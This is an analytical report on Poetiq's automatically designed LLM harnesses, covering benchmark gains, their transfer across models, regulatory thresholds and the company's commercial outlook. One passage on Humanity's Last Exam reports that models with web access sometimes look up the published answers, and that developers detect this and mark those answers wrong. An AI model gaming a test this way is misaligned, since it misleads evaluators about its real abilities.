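The gap between a model's scores in two harnesses can be large. Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a harness that had evolved with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench, the newer model scored 19.0% in the simple starting harness and 59.5% in the evolved one. An evaluator who used only the simple harness would have badly underestimated it. This is an extreme case, since the model had already scored about 62% in Anthropic's own harness at launch. On Polyglot, the same model scored 35.6% in the starting harness and only about one point more, 36.8%, in one that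 had evolved on that benchmark. It is hard to predict which combination of model, harness and task will produce a large gain.

A better harness can also let a weaker model outscore a stronger one. In Weco's tests on programming contests, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final AIDE² harness, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting harness. Both had a budget of $20 per run. Some runs with the starting harness ended early because their prompts had grown too long, so part of the difference comes from a basic flaw in that harness.

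Several laws use training compute, the number of calculations used in training, to determine which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Building a harness adds nothing to either total, because it uses the model without training it.

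The law still applies to models already above the threshold, but their safety tests may be out of date. Models below it are harder to deal with, since a good harness could make one as capable as a regulated model without triggering the same rules. The company that builds the harness is also unlikely to become responsible for the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model on other grounds, including its abilities and the tools it can use, but only if someone notices the change.

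Evaluators mainly respond with elicitation, which means trying hard to get a model's best performance before judging it safe. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to test with strong harnesses, tools and plenty of computing time, matching what misusers could realistically achieve. They are also expected to include safety margins, so that a model doesn't pass if a modest later improvement would make it dangerous.

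Retesting models at intervals lets evaluators account for harnesses that didn't exist at the first test. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation advances had accumulated, even if the model hadn't changed. A calendar rule is crude, but it can catch improvements in harnesses, which a compute threshold misses. If meta-systems can now produce a better harness in hours, six months is a long time to wait, and evaluators should also run automated harness design as part of the original test.

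A developer that offers a model only through an API can also watch for misuse and cut off accounts, because every call from a harness passes through the developer's computers. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer do this, so the safety margin has to cover whatever harnesses people build later.

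## Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Poetiq has reported record scores on several benchmarks besides ARC-AGI. The best evidence that the gains carry over comes from competitive programming, where Poetiq designed a harness around one model and then used the same harness to improve several others. The evidence from factual questions is much weaker. Poetiq measured all of these later results itself.

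Clients may want gains to carry over in two ways, and a company could be good at one and bad at the other. A client who switches from Gemini to GPT needs the same harness to work with the new model, while a client with a new kind of problem needs the meta-system to design a good new harness.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In February 2026 Poetiq reported a score of 55.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The previous best was 53.1%, by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released a few days earlier.

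The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the exam with a large group of outside experts and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Some questions include images. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, and each has a clear, known answer that a quick web search won't find. When the exam came out, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

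Poetiq's result appears in Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, dated 10 February. Tools such as web search make a big difference on this exam. On 12 February, Live Science reported that the highest score was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think, although Poetiq and Anthropic had already reported higher scores. This is probably because Google's model had no tools.

Zoom's table links to each developer's own announcement, so a listing there doesn't independently verify a score. It lists the system as "Poetiq Meta-System" and doesn't name the base models or give their scores without the harness. The 1.9 points are therefore Poetiq's lead over a competitor, and the harness's own contribution could be quite different. The harness added about two points if Poetiq used Opus 4.6 with the same tools, but ten if it used a model that scores 45% alone.

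Another company, Sup AI (2025), had already announced a score of 52.15% in December 2025 for a system that coordinates several models. It also ran the test itself, and it said in its press release that the exam's creators had not endorsed the result.

Poetiq leads Opus 4.6 by 1.9 points, or about 48 of 2,500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about one point, and the difference between them has a standard error of 1.4 points, so two equally good systems would be at least 1.9 points apart about one time in six. As with ARC-AGI-2, a question-by-question comparison would be a better test.

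A model with web access can sometimes find an exam's published answers, so developers have to look for this kind of cheating and mark those answers wrong. On 17 February, Anthropic (2026) lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection software found three more cases. That widens Poetiq's lead slightly, but a fair comparison would require checking Poetiq's answers with the same software.

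Mistakes in the exam are a bigger problem. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, warn that faulty questions can distort comparisons between models. They could confirm only about a quarter of the questions as originally written, and the models they tested scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on their corrected version, a change much larger than a two-point lead. The exam's makers may have made the problem worse by keeping questions that leading models got wrong, because a model will usually be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is incorrect.

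### SimpleQA and the difficulty of checking a fact

Poetiq's February announcement also included a result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. This result received less attention. For example, the description of *The Fastest Path To Super Intelligence* (2026), Y Combinator's interview with Fischer from later that month, mentions ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam but not SimpleQA.

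A SimpleQA score is hard to interpret without knowing the base model. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test, Epoch AI lists 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% for the best model. Switching models could therefore raise a score far more than most harnesses do.

The scoring method matters too. According to *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, a developer's report, an LLM grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One common score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

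F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

Suppose a model attempts all of 100 questions and gets 50 right. Its F1 is 50%. A harness makes it decline 30 questions where its confidence seems low, including five it had guessed correctly. It now has 45 right out of 70 attempted, and its F1 rises to 53%, even though the harness has added no knowledge and the model gives fewer correct answers. For some businesses this would be a real improvement, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

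A harness also has much less to work with on a test of stored knowledge than on ARC-AGI, because there are no solved examples to check an answer against. Suppose the question is when a little-known botanist won a certain medal, and the model answers 1931. Nothing in the question shows whether that is right. If the harness runs the question ten times and gets 1931 seven times, the model may still be repeating an error from its training data. Asking the model to check its work could even make it abandon a correct answer.

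A harness can still help in a few ways:

- It can compare answers from several models. This works best when the models make different mistakes.
- It can search the web and compare sources. SimpleQA then mostly measures how well the system searches, so a score with search isn't comparable with one from memory.
- It can have the model write code for calculations, which is useful for many of the mathematical questions in Humanity's Last Exam.
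- It can give the model more time to reason. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* lists GPT-5 at 46.0% without extended reasoning and 55.0% with it.

The last result is a little surprising, since thinking longer can't add a fact the model never learned. But it can help the model recall a fact it did learn, or rule out a date that conflicts with something else it has learned.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

In May 2026 Poetiq reported results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and two student competitions, the ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics. A model has to write a program that passes hidden tests within time and memory limits. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model without tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones on its first try.

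Poetiq used the problems from the second quarter of 2025. Its meta-system designed the harness using only Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Poetiq then ran the same harness with other models, without fine-tuning any of them. *Poetiq's Meta-System Automatically Builds a Model-Agnostic Harness That Improved Every LLM Tested* (2026) covers the results, which include these:

| Base model | Alone | With the harness | Gain | Share of failures removed |
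|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 90.9% | 12.3 points | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 High | 89.6% | 93.9% | 4.3 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 82.3% | 10.0 points | 36% |

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also improved.

These results are the strongest evidence that a Poetiq harness designed on one model can improve another. When software designs a harness by studying one model's mistakes, the prompts may suit only that model. For example, it might find a phrase that stops Gemini from ignoring a time limit, a mistake GPT never makes. The harness removed two-fifths of GPT-5.5's remaining failures. If it consisted mostly of fixes like that, it would have done little for GPT-5.5 or even made it worse.

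Poetiq's ARC-AGI-2 results are weaker evidence on whether the same harness helps different models. Poetiq changed the prompt and code before running GPT-5.2, and it has only an approximate score for Claude Opus 4.5. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the harness stayed the same, and each model has a score with and without it.

The harness eliminated a larger share of failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for the other two models, as the last column of the table shows, which suggests that it is still partly fitted to Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's gain of 4.3 points looks small mainly because it had only 10.4 points left to gain.

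The Gemini 3 Flash result may be the most useful to a client. With the harness, this cheaper model scored 82.3%, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Whether that saves money depends on how many calls the harness makes. In the verified ARC-AGI-2 run, the harness multiplied the cost per puzzle by 38.

The harness also put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 88.8%. Google didn't offer Deep Think through an API, so outsiders couldn't run the model to check that score.

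The contests took place about a year before Poetiq announced its scores, so newer models may have trained on published solutions. This would raise a model's score with or without the harness, so it casts more doubt on the 93.9% score than on the gains.

Some of the improvement could also be specific to the test problems, if the meta-system tuned the harness on the same problems that Poetiq later used for the scores. Testing other models can't rule this out, because every model faced the same problems. A better test would use contests held after Poetiq finished the harness, which should be easy because the benchmark keeps adding new problems.

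Programming contests also suit this kind of software. A problem statement usually includes a few sample inputs with the correct outputs, so a harness can test draft programs on them, as the ARC solver does with a puzzle's examples. It can also have the model write a second program that is slow but simple, run both on thousands of small random inputs, and look for differences, as human competitors do. If Poetiq's harness runs programs in this way, part of its gain comes from the ability to run code, which the models don't have when tested alone.

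### How many hard problems?

LiveCodeBench Pro sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. The hard ones have a Codeforces rating above 3000, which few human programmers reach. Poetiq's scores on them include 50.0%, 58.3% and 75.0%, so there were probably very few hard problems.

All three scores fit a set of 12:

- 6 of 12 is 50.0%
- 7 of 12 is 58.3%
- 9 of 12 is 75.0%

This is an inference from the percentages, not a published count. The benchmark had 584 problems at launch, but a single quarter has far fewer, and only some of those are hard. A set of 24 or 36 would also fit, because a set of fewer than 100 problems can produce a score of 58.3% only if its size is a multiple of 12. If Poetiq averaged several runs, the set could be even smaller, since four problems with three runs each would give the same percentages.

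With 12 problems, each is worth 8.3 points, so a rise from 50.0% to 75.0% would mean three more problems solved. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 25% to 75% for a score of 6 out of 12, and 47% to 91% for a score of 9. Even if the harness solved three problems that the model missed on its own, and lost none, chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in four.

The scores over all difficulty levels are better evidence because they cover more problems. But they depend less on whether a harness can help a model solve problems normally beyond it, which is what makes the hard problems interesting.

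### A different model and a different task

Other researchers have also found that automatically designed harnesses can work with more than one model. In *Meta-Harness*, software searched for better harness code by analyzing the code, scores and records of earlier attempts. One harness it found raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. The gain is smaller than most that Poetiq reports, but using five new models is a good test of whether a harness works beyond the models it was designed with.

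Moving a harness to a different task is harder. Poetiq's ARC solver would be useless on Humanity's Last Exam because the exam has no solved examples to run a program on. A harness can carry over when the tasks are similar. *DarwinX* evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent does jobs by typing commands, and then used it unchanged on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes bugs. Both tasks involve reading files, running commands and reacting to error messages.

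For less similar tasks, Poetiq designs another harness. Its results on ARC-AGI, Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench Pro suggest that this method can produce competitive systems for different kinds of problems, but they don't show how much people helped build each system. Poetiq claimed records on six benchmarks in August 2026. These might cover other kinds of problems, but The Innermost Loop doesn't name them.

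Six new benchmarks would be good evidence that the gains carry over if Poetiq chose them in advance and reported every result, but much weaker evidence if it tried 20 and published the best six. If Poetiq picks its own tests, it can also favour those with clear answers, where its method works best.

Outsiders have so far verified only one of Poetiq's main results, the 54% on ARC-AGI-2. The LiveCodeBench Pro results would be the most useful to verify next, because an outsider could run the same harness on new contests with several models and measure the cost.

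### Business problems without automatic checks

Most office work has no program that can check whether an answer is right. But a check can help at two separate points, and many businesses have a check at one of them.

During design, the meta-system uses a check to find which version of a harness works best. Poetiq bases this check on the few hundred examples that a client supplies. During use, the finished harness uses a check to determine whether to accept an answer or try again. ARC-AGI allows both kinds of check. Humanity's Last Exam has official answers that can be used to score a harness, but the harness has no reliable way to check its answer to a new question.

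Many business problems are more like the exam. Suppose a company wants to find every clause in its supply contracts that lets the supplier raise prices. Its lawyers have already marked these clauses in 300 old contracts, so the meta-system can count how many each version of the harness misses. When a new contract arrives, the harness can easily check that each clause it quotes is in the document, but not that it has found them all.

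This makes Poetiq's result on Humanity's Last Exam more relevant to such clients than its better results on puzzles and programming. But it is also the weakest evidence about the harness, because there is no matching score for the base models alone.

*Meta-Harness* provides somewhat better evidence. On a text-classification task, its harness was 7.7 points more accurate than a leading existing system and put a quarter as much text into the prompts. Businesses often need to sort text into categories, and the right category for a new document is usually unknown. Harnesses can therefore help even when there is no perfect way to check their answers during use.

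The usual substitute for such a check is to have a model judge the answers. A mistaken judge limits how much repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose the base model is right with probability *p*, and the judge accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. If attempts are independent and the harness stops at the first accepted answer, that answer is right with probability

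p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Take a model that is right 40% of the time and a judge that accepts 90% of right answers. The result depends heavily on how many wrong answers the judge lets through:

| Wrong answers the judge accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 55% |

Making more attempts doesn't raise these figures, because every accepted answer has the same chance of being wrong. Voting among several accepted answers can help if the wrong ones differ from one another. In practice, the judge's errors are probably not independent of the errors in the answers, because a model that misreads a clause while writing an answer is likely to misread it again while judging.

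Open-ended work, such as a strategy memo or a research plan, is harder still, because even the old examples may have no agreed right answer. Tang calls this a supervision bottleneck: once work is too difficult for experts to assess reliably, the best available judge may be the model that produced it, and a single copy of a model is poor at criticising its own complex reasoning. Tang's method organises several copies and fine-tunes on their work. Over two cycles, it raised performance per output token by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four open-ended benchmarks. This is encouraging, but part of such a gain can come from shorter answers, and Poetiq doesn't do this fine-tuning. Wen's survey also lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints on self-improving systems.

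A client can sometimes build the missing check. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports results from Noeri, another company that sells automatically improved AI, on tasks in law, finance, healthcare and other fields. On a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI for law firms, one version of Noeri's system fully passed 40.5% of tasks at 92 cents per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 18.5% at $6.40. Noeri reported these figures itself, and because it also trains the underlying model, they can't show what a harness would achieve alone. But they suggest that complicated professional work can be scored well enough to improve a system.

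Such scoring takes effort from people who know the work. For the contracts, lawyers would have to decide which clauses count as raising prices and how serious each kind of mistake is. They would also have to keep checking some of the results after the company starts using the harness, since new suppliers may word their contracts differently. If they check 100 randomly chosen contracts and find mistakes in ten, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 17%. The company can then compare the cost of those mistakes with what it saves on legal work.

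## Can a company built on other firms' models keep its lead?

Poetiq's benchmark records have not lasted long. OpenAI overtook its verified ARC-AGI-2 score within about a week, and a single model passed its score on Humanity's Last Exam within a month. By November 2026 the best models scored about 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without Poetiq's help.

Poetiq can lose its records and still have a business, but only if each new model works better with one of its harnesses than without it, by enough that clients will pay for the difference.

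### ARC-AGI-2 after the funding announcement

The best verified score rose from 54% to nearly 96% in under a year. ARC Prize's *Results* covers the models the foundation tested from June to November 2026. For earlier months, IntuitionLabs gives the scores of the updated Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.4 Pro, and Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro's score when it released the model.

| Date | System | Verified score |
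|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% |
| 3 February 2026 | Land's solver, mainly on GPT-5.2 | 72.9% |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% |
| 12 February | Gemini 3 Deep Think (updated) | 84.6% |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

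Land's solver, another independent harness, led for only nine days, until Google updated Deep Think. Two days after ARC Prize announced Land's score, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which came within four points of that score with no added harness. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Land's solver cost roughly 11 times as much as Opus 4.6. Land's solver cost $38.99 per puzzle, so the model alone cost about $3.50.

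Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most direct comparison for Poetiq because it replaced Gemini 3 Pro, the model behind the December record. Poetiq's harness had added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, at about $31 per puzzle. Without the harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, at roughly $1 per puzzle. A client who had paid for the harness in December could have got a much better result in February by switching to the new model and dropping the harness.

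By the autumn, cheap models had also passed the old record of 54%. ARC Prize lists 38 ARC-AGI-2 results between 9 June and 20 November, none of them from Poetiq, and 30 are above that record. Those 30 include 61.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, and 72.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same score as Land's solver.

Leading models now score so high on the benchmark that it leaves little room to measure what a harness adds. GPT-6.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 1.6 points and Claude Fable 5.2 by two, but a score of 95.8% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so even the order of the leading models is uncertain.

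### Other harnesses on the public puzzles

Rival harness developers moved quickly as well. These scores come from the public puzzles, so they don't belong in the same ranking as the verified ones:

| Harness | Accuracy | Cost per task | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq on GPT-5.2 | 75% | Under $8 | December 2025 |
| Symbolica on Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | – | 10 February 2026 |
| Imbue on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.1% | $8.71 | By April |
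| Squeeze Evolve | 97.5% | $5.93 | April |
| Confluence Labs | 97.9% | $11.77 | By April |

Symbolica's figure comes from its *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), and the next three come from *Reasoning on ARC-AGI public evaluation set V2* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. Wizwand also lists an older method, RSA, at 93.3% for $28.85 per puzzle. One version of Squeeze Evolve scored four points higher at about a fifth of the cost, so harnesses were getting both better and cheaper.

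Confluence Labs, another start-up that went through Y Combinator, has published its solver. It has an LLM write code for each puzzle's rule, lets the model build on its earlier work and gives it a precise way to measure success. The method is close to the one Poetiq published, but Confluence scored 23 points higher on the same puzzles, probably largely because it used newer base models.

By July, a model had caught up without a harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the model solved about 95% of the public puzzles at its highest setting, level with what Imbue's harness had managed by April. Its verified score, on hidden puzzles, was 90.4%, about five points lower. If Confluence's 97.9% fell by as much, it would be about 93%, roughly what GPT-5.6 scored without a harness in July.

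The best harnesses of early 2026 were perhaps three to five months ahead of the best single models. That lead can be worth paying for if a client has an urgent problem, but it leaves little time to sign a contract, connect the software to the client's systems and recover the cost.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, the next version of its benchmark, in March 2026. It replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player must find out what each move does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A system that finishes a game after a lot of trial and error scores worse than one that finishes it in fewer actions.

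Poetiq's published solver would be no use on ARC-AGI-3, because the benchmark's games come with no solved examples to test a program on. The company would need a new harness, and it doesn't appear to have published an ARC-AGI-3 result with one.

ARC-AGI-3's rules would also make it difficult for Poetiq to repeat its December success. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet has ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", though general settings that a model's maker offers to every API customer are allowed. For ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, ARC Prize had created a leaderboard category, Model Refinements, for entries like Poetiq's.

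Leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in May, when ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. The top score rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about four months, and no outside harness builder held it in that time.

Harnesses mattered a lot to that result, but OpenAI supplied the most important one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

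| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

(The costs are for the whole test.)

At the highest setting, changing the harness added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Poetiq's gain on ARC-AGI-2 was smaller, and its run cost 38 times as much as the base model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the 36-point gap as a reason to doubt OpenAI's announcement. The more awkward fact for Poetiq is that every OpenAI customer can use the same features.

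Poetiq can use them too. Its published solver starts every request afresh, so it loses the model's hidden reasoning after each round. The Astra results suggest that this could now be expensive, at least on long tasks.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Poetiq's 55.0% on Humanity's Last Exam lasted a little longer. On 5 March 2026, less than four weeks after the score appeared on Zoom's leaderboard, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and reported 58.7% with tools. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without them, both above Poetiq's result.

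The model makers reported these figures themselves, as Poetiq did with its own. They show that newer models scored higher than Poetiq's system, but not whether the harness had stopped being useful, because Poetiq doesn't appear to have run it on those models.

### Do better models make the harness unnecessary?

ARC Prize predicted part of this in the December 2025 article that reported Poetiq's record. It expected general refinement methods to move "behind the API" of commercial systems. A customer would then send one request, and the model maker's software would draft and check an answer before returning it.

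Claude Opus 4.6 already had two features of this kind in February. It adjusts how long it reasons to the difficulty of the request, which Poetiq's harnesses otherwise do by testing when to stop. It can also summarise the earlier part of a long conversation when the conversation nears a size limit. In its eight-day search for a better research agent, one of the main things Weco's software found was a better way to summarise past work. Anthropic's customers now get a version of this by changing a setting.

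GPT-6 Astra went further when ARC Prize let it run code in a separate harness called PRO-LONG. The model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Poetiq's solver has to manage this cycle of writing, testing and correcting code from outside the model, while Astra did it without a harness designed for that game.

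The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a broader version of the argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). From 70 years of AI research, he argued that building human knowledge into a program usually helps at first, but general methods win in the end because they make better use of growing computing power. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human ideas about the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods trained on large amounts of data beat systems based on expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

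A hand-written harness seems like the sort of thing Sutton warned about, because its prompts and voting rules contain someone's ideas about how to solve a problem, and a stronger model may not need them. The warning applies less clearly to Poetiq, whose meta-system searches for harnesses automatically. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep benefiting from more computing power. If a new model makes an old trick useless, Poetiq can run the meta-system again and drop the trick.

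His argument is more worrying for Poetiq if the question is who has the computing power. OpenAI and Google can search during training for good ways to solve problems, then build what they find into a model's weights. They pay for that once and every customer benefits, while Poetiq has to pay for extra model calls each time a client uses its harness.

ARC Prize also forecast that the highest accuracy on particular tasks would keep coming from specialised knowledge and checking programs added by outside developers, which is better news for Poetiq. A model maker can teach its model to check its work in general, but it doesn't know how a particular insurer wants to classify claims. A few hundred of the insurer's past decisions can show this, and Poetiq's method starts from examples like those.

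### Fischer's reply and Poetiq's own numbers

In *The Age of AI*, Fischer answers the objection by saying that a company can move its harness to each new model. If the harness is like stilts, a taller model still gains height from standing on them.

Poetiq's data partly support this. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the harness removed 57% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and 41% of the stronger GPT-5.5's, but it removed the smallest share of all, 36%, for the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. On ARC-AGI-2, it removed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's failures in the verified run. The figure for GPT-5.2 might be as high as 47%, but that compares a verified score without the harness to a public score with it.

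None of this suggests that a better model necessarily gains relatively less from a harness. Symbolica's results are less encouraging, though, and different harnesses evidently suit different models. Symbolica's agent added 20 points to Claude Opus 4.5 but only 10 to GPT-5.2, the stronger model on ARC-AGI-2. Going by the models' verified scores alone, the gain was also a smaller share of GPT-5.2's failures.

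Even if a harness keeps removing the same share of a model's failures, it will add few points on a benchmark that models have nearly solved. If it removed 40% of GPT-6.2's failures on ARC-AGI-2, the score would rise from 95.8% to 97.5%, or two more puzzles, which is too small a gain to distinguish from luck in a single run. But for a bank making a million decisions a year, cutting errors from 4.2% to 2.5% would prevent about 17,000 mistakes.

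The bigger gap in Fischer's reply is that GPT-5.5, the strongest model in Poetiq's published comparisons, is several releases old. It came before the models that solved ARC-AGI-3 and wrote their own tools for each game. A harness that adds a step the model skips, such as testing code before submitting it, should lose its value once the model does that step without the harness, while a harness that supplies a client's private knowledge should stay useful. Poetiq's benchmark results can't distinguish between these two kinds of value, because public benchmarks contain no such knowledge.

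### Why investors might still back Poetiq

The investors' case depends more on how little the record cost than on Poetiq keeping it. A team of six had taken first place on a well-known benchmark within six months without paying to train a large model. Training is the main expense for most companies that compete at the top of AI benchmarks. Poetiq mainly pays for staff and model calls, so $45.8 million should last a long time. If the company grew to 20 people at $500,000 each per year, salaries alone would take more than four years to use up the money.

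Poetiq's investors also don't have to guess which model maker will win. According to the press release reproduced in VCAonline's *Poetiq Raises $45.8M for AI Meta-System*, the system can work with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A backer of one of those companies loses if a competitor gets ahead, but Poetiq can switch to the competitor's models. Its harnesses also become cheaper to run when suppliers cut prices to win customers.

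Operator Collective sees the opportunity in fields outside coding and mathematics, where it is hard to generate enough artificial training problems for reinforcement learning. It calls Poetiq "essential infrastructure" for companies trying to get useful work out of AI. As an investor, it has a financial interest in promoting Poetiq, and its argument doesn't fit the evidence well. Poetiq's best results come from coding and puzzles, where model makers can most easily generate and check training problems themselves.

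The strongest part of the case is probably that Poetiq's system needs only a few hundred examples. Many businesses have a few hundred past decisions with known outcomes but will never have a million. ARC Prize makes the related point that collecting specialist knowledge and building checking programs is expensive. A company that made this work cheap would have something to sell even if the models were excellent.

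### The claim that 95% of companies get nothing from AI

Sellers of business AI often cite an MIT report to show that companies need help. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues from the university's NANDA project, says that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on it. If that were right, Poetiq would have a huge market of companies disappointed with generative AI.

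The evidence for the number is much weaker than its fame suggests. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior managers at industry conferences. None of these is a random sample of businesses. They counted a project as successful if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a project that produced modest savings might not count.

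The 5% success rate is also misleading because it counts many organisations that never tried the tools. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into full use. About one in four of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, which is fairly normal for new business software. General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use.

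Critics also pointed out that NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and that the report recommends agents that learn and remember as the solution. This gives the researchers a stake in the report's explanation of the problem, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

Even taken at face value, the report only partly supports Poetiq's case. It attributes failures mainly to tools that don't fit into a company's existing work or learn from feedback. A more accurate harness won't fix a badly chosen project or persuade staff to change how they work. More helpful to Poetiq is the finding that tools developed with outside partners reached full use about twice as often as those that companies built alone. The data are from the first half of 2025, before any of the models in Poetiq's benchmark results existed, so they are a poor guide to what businesses get from AI at the end of 2026.

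### Suppliers and imitators

Google and OpenAI sell Poetiq the model calls it needs, but also sell more expensive modes, such as Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro, that compete with its harnesses. They can change prices, withdraw a model that a client's harness depends on, or keep their best mode out of their API, as Google did with Deep Think. Poetiq can move clients to another supplier, but it would have to retest every harness. Its position would be much worse if one supplier's models became so much better than the others that switching meant a clear loss of quality.

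A profile of Poetiq on the job board Simplify lists the possibility that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will copy the harness and destroy the company's pricing power by 2027. The page gives no evidence for the date, but copying is a real risk because Poetiq's ARC solver is already public. Symbolica's agent, which scored ten points higher on the public set two months later, is only 350 lines of Python.

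The unpublished meta-system is harder to copy directly, but a competitor doesn't need to copy it if its own system works as well. DSPy and a similar free tool, GEPA, already let a developer improve prompts automatically, and a client can ask a coding agent to write and test harnesses overnight. Poetiq has never published a comparison of its meta-system with these alternatives on the same examples and budget, though that would be more useful to a possible client than another record.

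### What a client could afford to pay

The cost of extra model calls limits what Poetiq can charge. Suppose a company processes 10,000 documents a month. The base model costs 5 cents per document and gets 90% right, and each mistake costs $20 to fix. A harness that removes 40% of the mistakes saves $8,000 a month in corrections, before the cost of the extra model calls.

If the harness multiplies the model bill by four, the extra calls cost $1,500 a month, and the client could pay Poetiq anything less than $6,500 a month and still save money. If it multiplies the bill by 38, as in the verified ARC-AGI-2 run, the extra calls cost $18,500 and the client is better off fixing the mistakes by hand.

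If next year's model got 97% of documents right at the same price, the harness would still remove 40% of the mistakes, but that would be only 120 documents, worth $2,400. After the cost of making four times as many calls, Poetiq could earn at most $900 a month, 86% less than before.

Poetiq would do better with work where mistakes are much more expensive. At $1,000 per mistake, the same harness on the better model would save $120,000 a month, and the cost of the calls would hardly matter. Medical billing, large contracts and engineering checks might fit. Clients in these fields also demand more evidence before they trust a new supplier, and usually want someone else to have used it first.

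### Customers, product and staff

Poetiq does not appear to have publicly named a customer. Simplify's profile, from around September 2026, still listed the lack of named customers as a weakness and showed a single funding round. Poetiq may still have customers, since start-ups often work with clients who don't want publicity, but outsiders have no account of a business paying for a Poetiq harness and saving money with it.

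The product is almost as hard to assess. Public reports since the early-access offer in March don't mention a price list or a general release. They also don't give a newer team size. Poetiq had seven people in March and was hiring, so the team has probably grown.

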